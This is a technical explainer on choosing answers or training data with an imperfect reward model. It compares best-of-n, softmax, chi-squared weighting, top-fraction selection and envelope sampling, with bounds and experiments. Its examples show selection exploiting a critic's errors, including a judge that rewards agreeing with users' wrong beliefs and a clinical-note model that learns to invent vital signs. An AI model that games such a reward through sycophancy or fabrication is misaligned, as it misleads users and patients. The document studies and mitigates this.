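Suppose the base policy answers a question with A 99% of the time and with B 1% of the time. A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, but the critic gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 2. The critic looks accurate on ordinary samples, since it misorders only 2% of random pairs. But best-of-n selects B whenever it appears among the candidates.

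| Selection rule | Share of the training data that is B |
|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 4% |
| Best-of-16 | 15% |
| Best-of-64 | 47% |
| Best-of-256 | 92% |
| Softmax, β = 1 | 3% |
| Softmax, β = 0.25 | 36% |
| Softmax, β = 0.1 | more than 99% |

(The softmax figures assume unlimited candidates.)

Weak selection is clearly right in this case. Now suppose instead that B is really worth 2 and the critic is correct. The scores and the base policy are unchanged, so a rule that uses only those will choose B equally often in both cases. If it chooses B with probability q, it loses q points on average in the first case compared with always choosing A, and 1 − q points in the second compared with always choosing B. Whatever q is, at least one of these losses is half a point or more.

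Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a general version of this limit. They measure coverage with a coefficient

C = E_π*[π*(y)/π0(y)],

where π* is now any better policy that the developer would like to match. A high value means poor coverage. C is 100 for a policy that always answers B, and about 1 for one that always answers A. Let ε² be the critic's mean squared error on the base policy's answers. For any selection rule, there are problems on which it falls short of π* by at least

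¼ √(C · ε²)

in average true reward. In the example, ε² can be as large as 0.04 (an error of 2 on 1% of answers), and C is 100, so the formula gives the same half-point loss. Only a more accurate critic or a base policy with better coverage can lower this limit.

### When best-of-n falls short

Huang and colleagues then ask how close best-of-n comes to the limit. Leaving out constants, they show that its shortfall in average true reward is at most

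R · C · log(R/ε²)/n + √n · ε,

where R is the largest possible reward and n is somewhat larger than C. The first term falls as n grows, because the candidates are more likely to include answers as good as those of π*. The second term rises because best-of-n can make an answer up to n times as common, which allows an average error of up to √n · ε on the winners. They also construct problems on which the loss really does grow at about this rate.

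Even at the best n, the bound for best-of-n shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), while the limit for an ideal rule shrinks in proportion to ε. Making the critic's error ε 1,000 times smaller cuts the ideal rule's limit 1,000-fold but the best-of-n bound only 100-fold. Huang and colleagues attribute the gap to a tradeoff in choosing n. A larger n finds better candidates but also weakens the only protection against the critic's errors.

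Their alternative separates the two jobs. It maximises the average score minus β times a chi-squared (χ²) divergence from the base policy, defined as half the average of (π/π0 − 1)². The solution multiplies the base policy's probability for each answer by

w(y) = max(0, (r̂(y) − λ)/β),

where λ is a cutoff that makes the weights average 1. Answers that score below λ get no weight, and above it the weight rises in a straight line instead of exponentially. For four candidates with scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the results are similar to softmax weights.

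| β | Softmax weights | χ² weights |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.17, 0.21, 0.27, 0.35 | 0.16, 0.22, 0.28, 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.03, 0.09, 0.24, 0.64 | 0, 0.08, 0.33, 0.58 |
| 0.25 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.02, 0.98 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |

The difference is clear when a rare answer has an extreme score. Suppose a large pool contains equal numbers of answers with each of these four scores, plus one answer that scores 10. At β = 1, softmax gives that answer about 1,100 times the weight of one that scores 3, while the χ² rule gives it 4 times the weight. In the example with A and B, the χ² rule at β = 0.25 selects B 5% of the time, compared with 36% for softmax.

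To produce one answer for a user, the algorithm draws n candidates and uses them to solve for λ. It then goes through a set of candidates in order and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, stopping at the first one accepted. Leaving out constants, the loss is at most

√C · ε + β · C + ε²/β

once n is large enough for the chosen β. Setting β to ε/√C balances the last two terms and matches the limit for an ideal rule, apart from a constant factor. Drawing more candidates can't push the loss above this bound, as it can with best-of-n. But a developer doesn't know C or ε, so β still has to be set with true labels.

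Huang and colleagues tested the rule at inference time, with about 20,000 answers per prompt. The table shows how much each method changed Mistral-7B's accuracy on grade-school maths (GSM8K) and harder maths (MATH), compared with no selection.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-8,192 | GSM8K, χ² | MATH, best-of-8,192 | MATH, χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | −12% | +4% | −20% | +10% |
| Gemma-based | +22% | +25% | +47% | +46% |
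| Llama-based | +58% | +57% | +133% | +130% |
| ArmoRM | +64% | +53% | +102% | +91% |

The χ² rule prevented the damage from the weakest reward model but lost some of the gain from ArmoRM. The comparison favours the χ² rule because it uses the best β for each setting but a fixed, very large n for best-of-n. Huang and colleagues report that best-of-n with a well-tuned n did about as well.

Their theory predicts this for tasks with right and wrong answers. The ideal policy for these tasks is the base policy restricted to correct answers, which makes every correct answer more common by the same factor. When no answer has to increase by a much larger factor than the others, tuned best-of-n also comes close to the limit. The experiments therefore support the claim that best-of-n gets worse at large n, but not that best-of-n is inferior when n is tuned. A small trial on open-ended questions was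 too noisy to separate the methods.

Using the rule on training data would be simpler than using it at answer time. A developer would score n candidates per prompt, solve for λ, and use w(y) as the fine-tuning weights, without the accept-or-reject step. Huang and colleagues didn't train on the selected answers, although they cite an earlier preference-training method, χPO, that uses the same kind of penalty. In Russo's analysis, chi-squared limits raise the probability of rare actions slowly, including rare good ones, and this drawback carries over here.

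### When a tuned n is optimal

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable conclusion using a different assumption about the critic and a different measure of success. They assume that the critic misorders only a small share p of random pairs of base-policy answers, and they measure the true win rate, how often the selected answer is really better than a base-policy answer.

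Leaving out constants, they prove that best-of-n falls short of π* in win rate by at most

n · p · log(1/p) + E_m(π*, π0), with m = n/log(1/p).

E_m is the amount of probability π* would lose if each answer's probability were capped at m times its value under the base policy. If π* always gives the same answer, and the base policy gives that answer 1% of the time, E_m is 0.84 at m = 16 and zero from m = 100 upwards. No rule can do better in the worst case, apart from the logarithmic factor, so best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to optimal.

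Both analyses find that best-of-n gets worse when n is too large. They disagree about whether tuning n is enough because rare bad answers can affect average reward much more than win rate. Mean squared error can be small even when the error on a few answers is large. Average reward includes the full loss from those answers, while win rate counts each one as a single lost comparison, however bad it is. If 1% of the selected answers have a reward of −100, average reward falls by about 1, but win rate falls by at most one percentage point. Huang and colleagues' difficult cases depend on rare answers of this kind.

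The assumptions about the critic also differ, and neither implies the other. A critic that multiplies every true reward by 10 has a large squared error but misorders no pairs, while one that adds tiny random errors to the rewards of nearly equal answers misorders many pairs despite its small squared error. Win rate suits a chat product whose developers only want users to prefer the new answers. Average reward is the better measure if a few answers could do serious damage. Sriraman and Block prove that a low rate of misordered pairs can't guarantee a good average reward.

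The bound is also too loose to set n in practice. Critics often agree with human choices only 70 to 75% of the time. Even if half of the disagreements come from noise in the human choices, the critic's error rate p is above 0.1, so n · p exceeds 1 at n = 10 and the bound allows any win rate. Real critics do better than the bound suggests because many of the pairs they misorder are nearly tied. The bound is optimal in the worst case, and held-out labels are still the way to choose n.

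Because best-of-n can still overshoot, Sriraman and Block propose a variant that draws n candidates, keeps the top 1/m of them by score, and picks one of those at random. However large n is, no answer can become more than about m times as common as it was before selection. Drawing more candidates only locates the cutoff more precisely, and the bound becomes m · p + E_m + 1/n. Sriraman and Block also construct cases in which the χ² rule's win rate is worse than this variant's by any chosen factor.

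The table applies the variant to the earlier example with familiar and unfamiliar answers, assuming unlimited candidates.

| Share kept | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| Top 1/16 | 1.4 |
| Top 1/64 | 1.5 |
| Top 1/256 | 1.0 |
| Top 1/1,024 | 0.4 |

With m = 16, the true reward settles at 1.4, compared with 0.6 for best-of-1,024. Keeping only the top 1/1,024 is even worse than best-of-1,024, so the variant makes it safe to add candidates, but the choice of m still matters. In the same example, the χ² rule gives a true reward of 1.3 at β = 0.1 and 1.2 at β = 0.01.

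Sriraman and Block's paper contains no experiments. To build a training set this way, a developer could draw 256 candidates per prompt and fine-tune on the top 16 with equal weights. Splitting the same candidates into 16 groups and keeping each group's winner also gives 16 examples, with the same limit on how much more common any answer can become. By the critic's scores, the top 16 would beat a base-policy answer about 97% of the time and the group winners about 94%. The top 16 are also further from the base policy, at 2.8 nats compared with 1.8.

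### What soft selection caps

As the number of candidates grows, softmax selection approaches the base policy reweighted by the exponential of the scaled score, while best-of-n keeps moving towards higher scores.

Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026) analyse this limit in *Privacy Without Regret*, which studies how to keep a system's answers from revealing any one person's preference data. Their method adds Gumbel noise with scale β to each candidate's score, then selects the candidate with the highest noisy score. This is equivalent to sampling a candidate with softmax probabilities at temperature β, so the noise that protects privacy also weakens the selection.

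If the critic's errors are normal, the average overestimation under softmax selection levels off at σ_e²/β, as calculated earlier, whereas under best-of-n it can keep growing in proportion to σ_e√(log n). The drawback of softmax selection is that the critic's win rate for the selected answers also levels off below 100%. When scores are normal with standard deviation σ_s, the limit is Φ(σ_s/(β√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table uses the earlier example, in which true reward and error both have a standard deviation of 1.

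| Rule | Average overestimation | Win rate by the critic's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, β = 1, unlimited candidates | 1.0 | 84% |
| Softmax, β = 0.5, unlimited candidates | 2.0 | 98% |
| Best-of-16 | 1.25 | 94% |
| Best-of-256 | 2.0 | 99.6% |
| Best-of-4,096 | 2.6 | more than 99.9% |

In this example the cap does no good, because true reward rises by the same amount as overestimation, so limiting one limits the other. Jain and colleagues say that the true reward of best-of-n eventually falls, but normal errors that are independent of quality don't cause that. The cap is useful when the highest scores come mostly from error, but it is less certain in that case. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that if errors aren't normal, the bound on overestimation can grow exponentially as β falls. In the example with A and B, softmax at β = 0.1 selects the bad answer more than 99% of the time.

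Huang and colleagues report that softmax selection can miss the best possible guarantee at every β, while Jain and colleagues prove that it can reach that guarantee. The proof assumes normal errors, which explains the apparent conflict. It also requires a number of candidates that grows exponentially as β falls. Jain and colleagues estimate that rewards of up to 5 and β = 1 require at least 10,000 candidates.

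Jain and colleagues tested the methods at inference time on Phi-3-Mini, with 4,096 candidates and 12 combinations of reward model and test set. Softmax selection was more accurate than best-of-n in 5 of the 12. With the weakest reward model on GSM8K, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.2% and softmax raised it by 0.3%. With ArmoRM on college-level maths and chemistry questions, best-of-n raised accuracy by 8.4% and softmax by 3.4%. The χ² rule without privacy noise beat softmax in all 12 combinations and best-of-n in 9, though many differences were within the margin of error.

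The two sets of experiments don't agree well. Both used Phi-3-Mini, the Llama-based reward model and the same college-level subjects. Huang and colleagues found that best-of-8,192 raised accuracy by 25%, while Jain and colleagues, who say they followed the same set-up, found that best-of-4,096 lowered it by 13%. The cause is unclear, but the disagreement is a reason not to copy an n or β from a published result.

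The equivalent method for training data is softmax weighting of the candidates within each prompt, which needs no added noise. A developer who wants only one example per prompt can add the noise and keep the top candidate. None of these experiments trained a model on the selected answers, so they don't show whether the cap still holds after fine-tuning.

### Choosing which answers to label

Labelling the winners is one way to find and repair a critic's mistakes before it selects the final training set. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) propose envelope sampling, another way to choose which answers to label, in *How to post-train on a surrogate*. A surrogate is a score that stands in for the true reward and is easier to obtain, such as the verdict of an AI judge.

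One method for choosing which answers to label assumes that the true reward and the repaired score both stay close to the current score. Each one's difference from the current score can vary by at most S between any two answers, and the standard deviation of that difference under the model trained on the current score is also capped. Each possible repair within these limits would lead to a different trained model. The envelope distribution gives each answer the highest probability that any of these models could give it, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Sampling answers from this distribution minimises the largest ratio between the probability any of these models could give an answer and that answer's share of the labelled sample.

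In practice, the developer draws an answer from the model trained on the current score and accepts or rejects it. If that model gives the answer a probability of s, and only the limit S matters, the acceptance probability is

e^(−S/β) / (s + (1 − s) · e^(−S/β)).

With S = 1 and β = 0.25, the developer accepts an answer whose probability is 0.9 only 2% of the time, and one whose probability is 0.01 about 65% of the time. The labels therefore cover a wider range of the answers that training could favour. Any long text has a tiny probability, so unless S/β is very large, the developer accepts almost every draw and the method hardly differs from labelling the trained model's own answers. Dandapanthula and colleagues found that the adjustment was needed when the critic overvalued several bad answers by different amounts.

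Dandapanthula and colleagues tested envelope sampling on trivia questions in which the user states a wrong belief. The model could give only the correct answer or the user's answer. The base model was wrong 3.1% of the time. The judge rewarded agreement with the user, and a softmax tilt towards its scores at β = 0.25 raised the error rate to 37.7%. They then replaced the judge's score with the truth on the labelled answers. The error rate was still above 33% after 256 labels on answers drawn from the base model, compared with 2.1% after the same number on answers drawn by envelope sampling. Labelling all 116 possible answers took about 450 draws with the envelope and more than 14,000 with the base model. They calculated the tilted model exactly, so this experiment involved no fine-tuning.

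In another experiment, Dandapanthula and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to write clinical notes from transcripts of doctors' appointments. An AI judge scored the notes for completeness, but it overrated notes with invented vital signs. For each method, the researchers collected labels on eight notes, had another model rewrite the judge's instructions based on those labels, and trained the Qwen model with DPO. A stronger language model supplied the "true" ratings.

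| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality rating |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Labels on base-model notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Labels from envelope sampling | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope sampling prevented the damage, but the trained model scored hardly higher than the untrained one on the quality rating. No physicians reviewed the notes, and with only eight labels, chance could have affected the results considerably, although the gap of 0.095 between the two trained models had a 95% interval of 0.049 to 0.150.

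To choose a training set with this method, a developer would first train a trial model on the current critic's selections and sample answers from it for labelling, then repair the critic and rescore the original candidates before selecting the final examples. The closeness assumption usually can't be checked, and if the critic is wrong by much more than S, its worst mistakes may still go undetected. The labels are also of little use for choosing n or β, because the accepted answers don't have the same distribution as the winners at any setting. A developer would need a separate set of labelled winners to choose the strength of selection for the repaired critic.
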